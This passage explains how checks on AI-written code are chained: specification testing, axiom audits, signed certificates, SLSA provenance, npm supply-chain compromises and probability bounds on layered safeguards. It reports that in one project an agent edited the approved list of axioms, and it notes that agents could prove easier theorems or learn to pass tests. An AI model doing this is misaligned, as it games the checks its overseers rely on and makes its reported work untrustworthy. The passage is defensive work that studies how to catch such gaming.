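Even a specification that fully describes the output may omit running time. On the 100 easy problems, AxDafny verified 75 programs, but only 32 passed the original tests after translation into Python. The other 43 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The translated code is slow in places, and agents can also choose inefficient methods that are easier to prove correct.

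*Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) instead tests whether the code, its formal specification and a plain-English description agree. Dafny checks that the code meets the specification. In each of five other checks, GPT-4 recreates one of the three items from another, and the system compares the result with the original. For example, GPT-4 writes a new specification from the description alone, and Dafny tries to prove that the old and new specifications are equivalent. If the description mentions that the sorting routine keeps every item, the new specification will probably include the missing condition, and the equivalence proof will fail.

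With up to ten runs of each check, Clover accepted 52 of 60 correct textbook programs and rejected all 240 incorrect versions. The only fault in 60 of the incorrect versions was a specification that was too weak. Comparing specifications caught all 60. In another check, GPT-4 wrote a program from the weakened specification, and its output was compared with the original program's on five inputs. This check caught only 16. GPT-4 may have guessed the missing condition and written the right program anyway, as a programmer might on seeing a specification that requires ordered output.

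The three items can agree and still be wrong. If the description also omits the requirement to keep every item, a program that returns an empty list can agree with the other two. The same can happen if one model writes all three from a single misreading. The evidence comes from small programs and a 2023 model, and Clover needs specifications that allow only one output for each input.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) test the specification itself in *VeriContest*. They turn each postcondition into a program that takes an input and a proposed output and returns true or false. They run this program on wrong outputs, made by introducing bugs into correct programs or by altering correct outputs. A single wrong output that is in order but lacks an item, such as [] for [3, 1, 3], is enough to show that the weak sorting specification accepts incorrect results.

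The method could convert 85% of the postconditions in VeriContest's 1,006 problems. It found 60 that were incomplete, even though people had already reviewed them. One was for a program that returns the first and last positions of a value in a list, or −1 twice if the value is absent, but the specification accepted −9 and −8.

Passing such tests is only an approximate check that a specification is faithful, as *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) says of its own similar method. Wang and colleagues made 415 small changes that each weakened a postcondition, and their tests detected 334 (80%). To find every gap, the tests need, for each requirement, a wrong output that violates only that requirement. Returning an empty list tests whether the sorting specification requires the output to keep the input's items, and returning [3, 1, 3] unchanged tests whether it requires order.

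The reference specifications that supply the right answers can be faulty too. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of 762 as suspicious and found probable defects in 36 of them. One reference, for finding the smallest item in a list, didn't require the result to be in the list. Eleven specifications written by five AI models all included that requirement.

### Assumption audits as a gate

An assumption audit lists what a proof takes for granted and rejects the proof if the list contains anything unapproved. Lean can produce most of this list automatically by reporting every axiom that a theorem's proof depends on, including those used only by earlier results the proof relies on. A step that the producer left unproved also appears as an axiom. *AXLE* (2026) describes a tool that allows only three standard axioms from Lean's library.

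Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, use the same three axioms and also check that the theorem matches, byte for byte, the one their system gave to the agent, since an agent could otherwise prove an easier theorem without using any forbidden axioms. They then re-check each accepted proof in a clean copy of the project.

The audit can miss an assumption that is part of the theorem. Suppose the agent has to prove that a routine sorts every list, but proves only that it does so if it never loses an item. That proof needs no extra axiom for the audit to find. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) relies on other text checks and review by mathematicians to find such conditions. *KAPPA* (2026), which checks proofs in statistics papers, also reports which of a theorem's conditions the proof uses,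 so reviewers can concentrate on those.

Some assumptions are reasonable, such as that a cryptographic scheme is hard to break. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), certificates declare such assumptions so that a user can reject any not on an approved list. A person has to choose that list, and the producer must not be able to edit it. In the MIP\* = RE project, an agent changed the approved list, and a later audit found the change.

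A hostile producer may try to bypass Lean's normal checking. AXLE's tool doesn't defend against this, because it saves time by assuming that Lean has checked every statement in the normal way. A user who expects such attacks needs one of the stricter tools. No audit of this kind examines the specification. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) notes that listing a proof's axioms does not validate its meaning. The routine that returns an empty list would still pass the audit under the weak specification, because its proof needs no improper assumption.

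### Is a specification as hard to write as the program?

A common objection to formal verification is that a full specification is as hard to write as the program, so people will make just as many mistakes in it. VeriContest offers some support for this. Its median specification has 26 lines, compared with 33 lines of code. On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%. However, models have seen far more code than specifications, and newer ones may do better.

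Proofs are becoming less of an obstacle. In May 2026, the best model on VeriContest proved 13.8% of the programs correct on its first attempt. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems derived from the benchmark, at a cost of $1,792. They used a different verifier and allowed retries, so comparing the two results doesn't directly measure progress. Still, as proofs become cheaper, writing the specification becomes a larger share of the remaining work.

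The objection is weak for narrow safety properties. The rule that a filter never reads outside its packet is short and applies to every filter. Kernel experts can write it once, review it carefully and use it for thousands of programs, so the agent never has to write it. Some full specifications are also much simpler than the code. For example, a slow sorting routine and an elaborate fast one both have to return the same items they were given, in order.

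For much ordinary software, though, the objection holds. Chen and Cheng's project-management system needs many rules of its own, such as who may close a task. A full specification would repeat most of the decisions in the code and change whenever the users changed their minds. Anyone who misunderstood the users would put the same misunderstanding into the specification. Stating the rules twice can still expose slips that appear in only one version, but the objection is roughly right about how much work this takes.

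Lahiri recommends matching the specification to the need, from a few tests at ambiguous points to a full specification where reliability matters most. For the project-management system, a team could prove that users can't read other teams' projects, and rely on tests and review for everything else. The proof would support a claim about privacy, but wouldn't show that the system works.

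## What does a signed certificate establish about the code that runs?

The machine that loads the packet filter may not be the one that tested it or checked its proof, so it needs a way to verify that the exact file it is about to run passed those gates. A signed certificate can establish that someone holding a particular key vouched for a file with a particular digest, but not that their claims about the file are true. In 2026, attackers repeatedly published malicious software with valid signatures.

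### Tying a verdict to a file

Suppose the test harness has just accepted the filter's bytecode, in a file named `filter.o`. Four steps tie the verdict to that file:

1. The harness computes the file's digest with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits.
2. It writes a claim about the file, such as "the file with this digest passed these tests".
3. It signs the claim and the digest together with a private key.
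4. Before running the filter, the loading machine checks the signature with the matching public key. It then computes the digest of its own copy and compares it with the signed one.

If an attacker changes one byte of the filter, the digests no longer match. If the attacker also changes the digest in the claim, the signature check fails. An attacker could combine "passed" from one certificate with the digest from another if the claim and the digest were signed separately.

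A malicious producer could try to prepare two files with the same digest, a harmless one for the gates and a harmful one for the kernel. Finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2^128 attempts with SHA-256, or roughly 10^19 years at a trillion attempts a second. The older MD5 and SHA-1 are unsafe for this purpose because researchers have produced matching pairs for both.

The loader also has to run the same bytes it checked. If it computes the digest of a file on disk and then opens the file again to load it, someone could swap the file in between. It should read the file once, then check and load that copy.

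In-toto, an open-source framework for recording how people and machines produce software, defines a common format for these claims. This in-toto statement records the filter's test result. It is simplified here, with shortened digests and short names in place of the web addresses that normally serve as identifiers.

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "filter.o",
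      "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c...41e7" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "test-result v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [
      { "name": "port-23-tests",
        "digest": { "sha256": "c07a...d95b" } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The subject identifies the file, the predicate is the claim about it, and the predicate type specifies which fields software should expect. The name `filter.o` is only a label, so the loader should rely on the digest. The tests have a digest too, because otherwise someone could replace them with a weaker set under the same name and claim that the filter had passed the original tests.

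### Two different claims

A provenance statement has the same layout, but its predicate records which platform built the file, from which source code and with which settings. The statement above records that a check passed. Neither implies the other, since a filter with accurate provenance can fail every test, and a filter from an unknown machine can pass them all.

Neither signature makes its claim true. If a bug makes the harness report a pass when the tests never started, the signing service will sign that result too. Tests that miss 10% of bad filters still miss 10% when their results are signed. A provenance statement can correctly name a build machine that an attacker has taken over.

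The user therefore has to decide which signer to trust for each claim. A loader that accepts any statement signed with any trusted key would accept a proof result signed by the build system, even if the build system never checked the proof. A better rule is to accept proof results only if they are signed with the proof checker's key, accept provenance only if it is signed with the build platform's key, and refuse the filter if either statement is missing, as in any fail-closed cascade.

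### Keys, expiry and old approvals

The test harness runs untrusted code, so it is a poor place to keep a private key. A separate service can hold the key and accept verdicts only from the gates. A hardware security module, which signs data without revealing its key, makes the key much harder to copy. But an attacker who controls the signing service can still use the module to sign anything while that control lasts.

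An attacker may not need the key. Suppose version 1 of the filter passed its tests in August. In September, someone discovered that it reads past the end of truncated packets, and the team released version 2. An attacker who can deliver files to a machine could carry out a replay attack by sending version 1 with its original certificate. The signature is valid, the digest matches, and the filter did pass its tests.

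One defense is to include a version number in the signed claim and have each machine reject any version older than the newest it has loaded. If the team has to return to version 1 in an emergency, it can sign that file again with a higher number. The claim should also name the specification and the intended environment, so that an attacker can't use an approval for a test machine on a production kernel.

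A newly installed machine has no record of earlier versions, so approvals also need an expiry date. If approvals last 30 days, an attacker can replay one for at most 30 days. One-day approvals reduce that limit to a day, but if the signing service is down for more than a day, a fail-closed machine that restarts can't load its filter.

Revocation withdraws an approval early, but only if the machine receives the notice in time, which was the problem browsers had with OCSP. Revoking a stolen key is harder. Suppose someone steals a key on June 10 and the team notices on July 10. The team would like to keep the approvals it signed before the theft, but the thief can backdate a claim to before June 10. Without an independent record of when each signature appeared, the team has to reject every signature made with that key and sign the good files again.

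### A gate that also checks the file

A loader doesn't have to trust the signer about properties it can check itself. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) describes a gate that verifies a signature and then examines the code again. McCann works for Mashin, which makes the system.

The gate protects a system for running AI workflows. Small programs called executors decide what should happen next, such as calling a model or fetching a web page. An executor must return these actions as a list of requests rather than perform them directly, and a central interpreter checks permissions before carrying out the requests. McCann calls an executor "pure" if it can only compute and return such requests.

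The executors are in WebAssembly, a portable bytecode format. A WebAssembly module has to list every outside function it can call, and the gate compares this list of imports with a whitelist of permitted functions. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this check, because the gate only has to establish what the module can call, not what it will do when it runs. The check wouldn't work for the system's older executors, which run on the Erlang virtual machine and can choose which function to call at runtime.

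Each module comes with a "purity proof", which lists its imports, classifies each one and states whether the module is pure. McCann says this is closer to an attestation than to the logical proofs in proof-carrying code. A certificate holds the module's digest, the proof's digest, a signature over both, and metadata such as the date and the whitelist version. The gate makes six checks and refuses the module if any of them fails:

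1. The signature is valid for the digests of the module and proof that the gate received.
2. The module's digest matches the one in the certificate.
3. The proof's digest matches the one in the certificate.
4. The import list in the module itself matches the list in the proof.
5. Every import is on the current whitelist.
6. The proof's conclusion is "pure".

One of the modules McCann tested has four imports, which get the length of the input, read the input, set the output and write a log message. If an attacker adds a fifth import that opens a network connection, the module's digest changes and the old signature no longer works. An attacker who has stolen the signing key can sign a new proof, but the fourth check fails if the proof omits the new import, and the fifth check fails if the proof includes it.

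McCann writes elsewhere in the paper that someone with the stolen key could circumvent the gate entirely, but that doesn't follow from the six checks as he defines them. The gate keeps impure modules out by checking their imports again. The signature mainly records who approved the module, which is useful to an auditor or to another company that receives the module's results.

The fresh check doesn't cover the permitted functions. If the logging function secretly sent its messages over the network, a module that used it would still pass. The permitted functions are part of the trusted computing base, along with the WebAssembly runtime, the whitelist, the gate and the interpreter. So far, only code review supports the claim that the permitted functions are harmless. A pure executor can also run forever, or hide a secret in a URL that it passes to the interpreter to fetch.

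Revocation is another weak point. The system has no revocation list, so an operator withdraws old certificates by raising the minimum whitelist version that the gate accepts. But the signature, as the paper defines it, doesn't cover the metadata, which includes the version, so anyone who can edit a certificate could enter a newer version without invalidating the signature. The fifth check still catches functions removed from the whitelist, but the operator can't reliably withdraw a module whose imports are all still allowed. Signing the metadata as well would fix this.

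The check takes 39 to 42 microseconds per module according to the paper's abstract and conclusion, but its detailed results give medians of 49 and 53 microseconds for two production modules and 11 for a minimal one. Both sets of figures are negligible next to a language model call, which takes about 800 milliseconds in McCann's example. The gate also stores the digests it has accepted, so later runs skip the cryptographic checks until the whitelist or the certifier's key changes.

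There is much less evidence that the gate is secure. McCann evaluated four programs, and his correctness tests checked whether they returned the right kind of request and gave the same output each time. Those tests didn't include altered or impure modules. No proof checker has verified his pen-and-paper proofs about the gate.

McCann also proposes that a company's runtime could sign a record that it checked a certificate and ran the module, so that a partner company could rely on the results. He says the partner wouldn't have to trust the runtime individually. But the runtime signs the record with its own key, so a dishonest operator could sign the record and run different code.

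### Sigstore's short-lived certificates and public log

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets people sign files without keeping a private key. To sign the filter's test result, the gates' signer would create a new key pair and prove its identity with a short-lived token signed by a provider such as GitHub or Google. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, would then issue a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity for ten minutes. The signer would sign the result and discard the private key, and Sigstore's public log, Rekor, would record the signature.

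The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone checks the signature, so the verifier checks that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. It gets that time from the log or a separate timestamping service, so a thief who obtained an old private key couldn't use it to backdate new signatures.

The verifier also has to check that the certificate names the expected identity. Anyone with a suitable account can get a Sigstore certificate, so a valid signature from an unknown signer establishes very little about the code.

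The log makes it hard to alter or remove a record unnoticed. It combines its entries' digests in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one digest covers the whole log. Changing an old entry would change this final digest, and anyone who had kept a copy of the earlier digest could detect the change. In a log of a billion entries, about 30 digests are enough to show that a particular entry is included, because 2^30 is about a billion.

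However, the log accepts false claims as well as true ones. It mainly helps those who monitor it notice misuse, such as a project that gets an alert whenever its identity is used to sign a release. A signed approval also remains valid after its certificate expires, so Sigstore alone doesn't prevent someone from replaying an old filter.

Discarding the private key prevents attackers from stealing it later, but an attacker who gets the identity token, or runs code that can request one, can still obtain a genuine certificate.

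### SLSA's build levels

How much a provenance record is worth depends on how well the build platform protects its builds and its signing credentials. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used specification for provenance, defines levels of protection. The current version, 1.2, has four build levels:

| Build level | Main requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
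| 0 | None | The user has no provenance to check |
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Someone can forge it easily |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | One build may interfere with another or get hold of signing credentials |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds and keeps signing secrets out of their reach | The source code or build instructions may be malicious |

The level describes the platform, and a valid signature doesn't show which level the platform meets. Provenance identifies the platform, but the user has to know how well that platform isolates its builds.

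According to SLSA, Level 2 already helps against impostor packages, because an attacker can't produce provenance from a source repository they don't control. Level 3 moves trust from individual developers to the platform. On GitHub, for example, developers can reach Level 3 by using a shared build workflow instead of writing their own, but they then have to trust whoever controls it.

SLSA allows a verifier to check a package's provenance, vulnerability scans and code-review records and sign one summary, so that each user doesn't have to check them all. But the summary is one more signed claim, and users have to trust the verifier's rules as well as its key.

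### The TanStack compromise

The JavaScript package registry npm uses many of these mechanisms. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* explains npm's "trusted publishing" feature, which became generally available in July 2025. A package's maintainer registers a GitHub repository and one of its workflow files with npm as the permitted publisher. Each time the workflow runs, it gets an identity token from GitHub, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that lasts only a few minutes, so maintainers no longer need a long-lived password or token that someone could steal.

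On May 11, 2026, an attacker used this system to publish malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a set of popular web development libraries. Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026), written for the project, counts 84 malicious versions across 42 packages, published within about six minutes. They stole credentials from machines that installed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* cites figures from the security company Socket showing that one affected package gets more than 12 million downloads a week.

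An automated check ran code from an outside attacker's proposed change and gave it too much access to the project. That code left altered files in a cache, and the release build later used them. The attacker's code then ran inside the genuine release build and used the build's own identity to publish. The attacker didn't steal a long-lived npm token or change the publishing workflow.

The tests failed in both release builds, so the workflow skipped its official publishing step. The gate worked, but it controlled only that step. Any code running in the workflow could obtain a publishing credential, and npm didn't require a separate review of each release. This is the same failure of complete mediation as an agent copying its bytecode straight onto a production machine.

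The provenance correctly identified the repository, workflow, branch and build platform. A user who checked whether the package came from TanStack's usual pipeline would have confirmed that it did and still installed malware. Isolation between builds would have kept the altered cache out of the release, but the pipeline lacked it.

People disagreed about which SLSA level the packages had met. Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity said the packages carried valid Build Level 3 attestations, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). He called Mini Shai-Hulud the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations.

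The SLSA project agreed that the signatures were valid, but said that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The attack poisoned another build's cache, gained access to the platform's secrets and influenced a later build's environment, all of which a Level 3 platform must prevent a build from doing.

SLSA's argument is stronger, although SLSA has an interest in defending its own specification. The levels describe what a platform guarantees, and the attack showed that this platform didn't provide the required isolation. StepSecurity's broader point still holds at Level 3, because provenance identifies the pipeline but doesn't show that it behaved as intended.

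A Level 3 platform would have blocked the route through the cache, but it wouldn't have corrected the original mistake of running an outsider's code with too much access, which attackers can exploit in other ways. SLSA also suggests an alert whenever a failed build publishes a package, which could have exposed this attack within minutes. Linsley considered the failed tests lucky, because a more careful attacker might have kept them passing and gone unnoticed for hours longer.

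As another check, someone else could rebuild the package from the same source on separate machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file, the malicious package would have had a different digest from the clean one.

heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack turned off its build caches and removed the risky trigger that had run outsiders' code. It also pinned its third-party build components to fixed commits, so later changes to them can't silently change the build. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes GitHub's wider response, which included safer defaults in June for workflows that fetch outsiders' code. Another June change makes a high-impact npm account read-only for 72 hours after someone changes its email address or uses a recovery code. That gives the owner time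 to notice a takeover, but it wouldn't have stopped the TanStack attack, which didn't need anyone's account.

### More valid records for malicious packages

Attackers struck again in August, publishing ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that generates code for web applications. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance. The claim that npm's publishing process had produced them was true, so a rule that accepted any package with valid provenance would have let them through. Users needed a gate that examined the packages' contents.

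A provenance record can be informative without protecting anyone. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports a September case in which another malicious npm release had valid provenance. The record was in Sigstore's public log and correctly named the commit used in the build, but the attacker had written that commit. An isolated Level 3 build would have produced the same malicious package from that source.

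The missing check was whether the project had approved the commit. SLSA 1.2 has a separate Source Track for this, which records who was involved in a change and whether the project's review rules were in force. A user could require this record as well as build provenance. But a review record shows only that a review took place, and the reviewer may have missed the problem. The record also offers limited protection against a trusted contributor like the XZ attacker.

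### The renamed repositories

In October 2026, Help Net Security reported a flaw in how npm identified repositories for trusted publishing. GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same if the repository gets a new name or owner. The identity token includes this number, but npm checked only the repository's name.

If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository without updating npm, someone else could claim the old name and gain permission to publish the package. Researchers at Bloom Security demonstrated this with a package and repositories of their own, and found more than 1,500 npm packages exposed in the same way, which together get more than a million downloads a month.

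The token correctly showed that the request came from a repository with the registered name. The provenance would also have been valid, and would have named the attacker's repository. npm failed to check whether this was the same repository the maintainer had approved. As SLSA says, attackers can't produce provenance from a repository they don't control, but here they could take control of the name that npm trusted.

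*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* includes a case called MavenGate, in which people could take over packages by re-registering the abandoned web domains and old GitHub usernames connected to them.

Bloom reported the npm flaw on June 6, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it on June 9. GitHub announced a fix on October 2. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless someone uses it, and its first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. It was unclear from GitHub's statement whether this also applied to configurations that had published before the change. Bloom said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

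Help Net Security advises maintainers to delete and recreate any configuration that points to a renamed or transferred repository. Users can check that a package's provenance names the repository they expect, but someone who still expects the old name could approve the attacker's repository. Comparing the repository's permanent number would prevent this, provided the user recorded it while the original owner controlled the repository.

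## When does a stack guarantee something that no single check does?

A proof about the packet filter's source code doesn't show which file the kernel loads, and a valid signature on that file doesn't show that the code is safe. With a reliable compiler in between, the two together can support a conclusion about the code that actually runs. This is composed assurance, a justified conclusion about code that rests on several checks together. (The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, use the phrase more narrowly, for evaluating a product built from separately evaluated ones.)

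Checks can combine in three ways:

- They can cover different properties. If one gate shows that the filter never reads outside the packet and another shows that it always finishes, a filter that passes both has both properties.
- They can form a chain, in which each check supplies a premise that the next one needs.
- They can look for the same fault, as when a static analyzer and a test suite both look for reads past the end of the packet.

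Only a chain of checks leads to a new kind of conclusion. Checks on different properties give a list of their separate results, and checks for the same fault can only make us more confident that it is absent.

### Checks on different properties

A list of separate results can be what a user needs, but it can also have gaps. Suppose one set of tests covers truncated packets and another covers packets with unusually long headers. Neither covers a truncated packet with a long header, where a length check could easily go wrong. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that a safety argument that deals with two hazards separately must also cover the case where both occur together.

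In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else. The assessors are 90%, 95% and 80% confident in the corresponding parts of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby take the weighted average, 90.5%, as the confidence in the whole argument before adjusting for doubts about how the risk was divided. That average suits a question about the next incident, if incidents occur in those proportions. It is too high for the claim that all three parts are free of flaws, which can't be more likely than the weakest part, at 80%. A designer of code gates usually cares about whether all the parts are free of flaws, because an attacker would aim for the weakest one.

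### From source code to running code

For the packet filter, the chain has three premises:

1. The source code meets the policy.
2. The compiled file preserves the source's behavior.
3. The loaded file is the one the compiler produced.

Therefore, the running code meets the policy.

"Preserves" means that the compiled file does only what the source code allows. The policy allows everything the source does, so it also allows everything the loaded file does.

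Each premise needs its own support. A proof tool can support the first, a verified compiler the second, and a digest comparison at load time the third. None of these reaches the conclusion alone, because the proof tool never handles the bytecode and the digest comparison has nothing to do with the policy. If any premise is missing, the conclusion can be false even though the other two are true:

| Missing premise | What can go wrong |
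|---|---|
| The source meets the policy | The source keeps packets for port 23. The compiler translates it faithfully and the digest matches, so the kernel runs the faulty filter exactly as the agent wrote it |
| The compiled file preserves the source's behavior | The source checks the packet's length, but a compiler bug removes the check. The proof about the source is still valid, and the digest matches the faulty bytecode |
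| The loaded file is the one compiled | An attacker substitutes last month's filter, which has a known flaw. The proof and the compiler's work are both correct, but they concern a different file |

The compiler's guarantee also depends on the proof about the source. C leaves the effect of some errors, such as reading outside an array, undefined, and a compiler may translate a program with such an error in any way. Even CompCert, the verified C compiler, guarantees to preserve the behavior only of programs without them. The second premise therefore can't be relied on until memory safety has been proved.

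The chain above ends with the loaded file. If the kernel then translates the bytecode into processor instructions, the argument needs a fourth premise, that this translation preserves behavior too.

A designer can often shorten the chain. A proof about the bytecode replaces the first two premises with one. For memory safety, the kernel checks the bytes it is about to run, so it needs none of the three premises. McCann's gate similarly rechecks a module's imports instead of relying on the signer. The full chain is most useful for properties that the loader can't check, such as dropping every packet for port 23.

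### Conditions for the chain to hold

All the premises must be about the same artifacts. If a tool reformats the source after the proof, the proof is about a file that nobody compiled. A provenance record can close this gap by listing the digests of both the source and the compiled file.

Each term must also mean the same thing in every premise. Suppose the proof assumes that every packet starts with its IP header, but the packets the kernel passes to the filter start with a 14-byte Ethernet header. The filter then looks for the port in the wrong place. It may keep packets for port 23 even though the proof is valid for the packets it describes, the compiler is correct and the digest matches.

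Each assumption behind a premise needs support from another check, or a person has to accept it knowingly. The filter's proof might assume that the kernel reports each packet's length correctly, which puts that kernel code in the trusted computing base.

The checks in a stack must not rely on each other in a circle. Suppose the filter calls a helper function that returns a position in the packet, and then passes that position back on the next call. The filter's proof assumes that the helper returns only valid positions, and the helper's proof assumes that the filter passes only valid ones. Both proofs can be correct while both programs misbehave, because one bad position can lead to the next. Checking that the first position is valid repairs the argument, since each valid position leads to another and so all of them are valid. Philipp similarly avoided a circle by using a checker that depended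 on neither Verus nor its solver.

Finally, the argument covers only code that went through the gates, so there must be no route around them like the one the TanStack attacker used.

### Adding the doubts

Suppose the team thinks there is a 1% chance that the source violates the policy despite the proof, perhaps because the specification is wrong. It puts the chance of a compiler fault that affects this filter at 0.5%, and the chance that the kernel loads the wrong file at 0.1%. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the chance that it is false is at most the sum:

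```
1% + 0.5% + 0.1% = 1.6%
```

This holds whether or not the premises are independent. When two premises are false together, the sum counts that case twice, which can only make the total too high. Dependence also makes little difference here, because the chance that at least one premise is false can't be below 1%, the largest of the three individual chances. If the premises were independent, it would be about 1.59%. The team should work on the specification first, since perfect control over loading would remove only 0.1 percentage points.

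The sum adds the chance that each premise is false after its check has passed, not each gate's false-accept rate. If a gate accepts all good filters and 10% of bad ones, and 1% of the filters that reach it are bad, then about 0.1% of those it accepts are bad. The figure was 9% in the earlier example, where half of the first attempts were bad.

The sum becomes less useful as the chain grows. With 50 premises and a 1% doubt about each, the upper bound on the total doubt is 50%, but the actual doubt would be about 39% if the premises were independent and could be as low as 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this method the "sum of doubts" and no longer recommend it for general use, because it gives very low confidence in the conclusion of a large argument.

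When the steps in a chain depend on one another, the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Barrett and colleagues considered whether a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The estimates were 48% for detecting the attack in time, 81% for then revising the safety case, and 56% for then taking the system offline. The product is about 22%. The chances of failure at each step add up to 115%, so summing them provides no assurance.

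### Two checks for the same fault

Now suppose the analyzer and the tests each miss 10% of filters that read past the end of a packet. Out of 1,000 such filters, each accepts 100. If they accept the same 100, the second check adds nothing. If they accept entirely different ones, no bad filter passes both. Independence would put the overlap at 10 filters, or 1%. In general, if the two checks miss shares a and b of the faults, the share that both miss lies within these limits:

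```
max(0, a + b − 1)  ≤  share missed by both  ≤  min(a, b)
```

The separate miss rates can't narrow this range. A designer has to run both checks on the same faulty programs and count the ones that both accept.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the form of the argument matters by applying several formulas to the same three claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| How the claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
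|---|---|
| It needs all three, with no assumption about independence | At least 55% |
| It needs all three, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but the weaker ones add nothing | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and the doubts are independent | 99.7% |

A team that treats a chain as three independent checks for the same fault could therefore report 99.7% when the evidence justifies only 55%.

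Even when two checks look for the same fault, the team may be unsure whether they are independent enough. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. Treating the two as independent gives a combined confidence of 99.5%. The assessors are only 90% confident that the methods are diverse enough, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 0.9 and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, because the multiplication gives neither check any credit if the methods are not diverse enough. Their formula for checks that overlap completely would keep the 95%, which seems a more sensible minimum.

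### A channel that might be perfect

Two ordinary programs rarely fail independently, because an input that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which multiplying probabilities is still justified. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems, or channels, can shut down the reactor. One channel has about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so its target was to fail no more than once per 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

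A packet filter could have the same arrangement. Suppose an AI agent writes a large filter with hundreds of rules, and behind it the team puts a ten-line guard that drops every packet for port 23. Tests suggest that the large filter wrongly keeps one in 1,000 of those packets. The guard has a machine-checked proof, and the team believes there is a 1% chance that it has any fault. Littlewood and Rushby's result gives this upper limit on the chance that the next packet for port 23 gets through:

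```
1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000
```

The reasoning is as follows:

1. The packet gets through only if both the large filter and the guard fail to drop it.
2. A perfect guard never fails, so the guard must have a fault.
3. In the worst case, a faulty guard fails on every packet that the large filter gets wrong.
4. The guard either has a fault or it doesn't, whichever packet arrives. Once we know both probabilities, a failure of the large filter on this packet tells us nothing about whether the guard has a fault, so we can multiply them.

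If the 1% were the guard's failure rate per packet, the last step wouldn't work, because this packet might be difficult for both programs.

The result means that there is a 99% chance that no packet will ever leak through and a 1% chance that up to one in 1,000 will, rather than a steady leak of one in 100,000. It doesn't apply to an attacker who has found packets that the large filter always keeps, because the first probability is then 1 instead of 1/1,000, and the limit rises to 1%.

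The same reasoning works for gates. If tests accept 10% of bad filters and the proof checker has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both accept the next bad filter is at most 0.1%. This assumes that the filter comes from the same population as those used to measure the 10% rate. If the producer has learned to pass the tests, the bound rises to 1%.

In practice, nobody knows either probability exactly, and doubt about one can spread to the other. If the large filter fails in testing, the team may wonder whether it misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on the guard as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes that could defeat both channels, and count each of them as certain failure:

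```
C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B
```

P_A is the chance that the ordinary channel fails on a demand, and P_B is the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, both given that no common cause is present. With C at 10^−5, P_A at 10^−3 and P_B at 10^−2, the total is about 2 × 10^−5. If better engineering reduced both P_A and P_B to 10^−4, their product would fall to 10^−8, but the total would still be just above 10^−5 because of C.

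In 2005, a common cause disabled both the fuel control and the fuel warning on an Airbus A340. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving the fuel gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The common cause was a mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy fuel computer.

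The inputs are hard to justify. Engineers can support a P_A as low as about 10^−4 through random testing if the tests match the demands of real use and there is a reliable way to judge each result. P_B is harder to justify. A valid proof doesn't make it zero, since the specification may be wrong, and a single failure in testing refutes the claim of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10^−2 to 10^−4 credible but acknowledge that there was no experience in assessing such probabilities. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* tries to fill this gap with operating experience from similar earlier systems. AI-written guards would need a comparable record, and a change of model or specification might make old experience less relevant.

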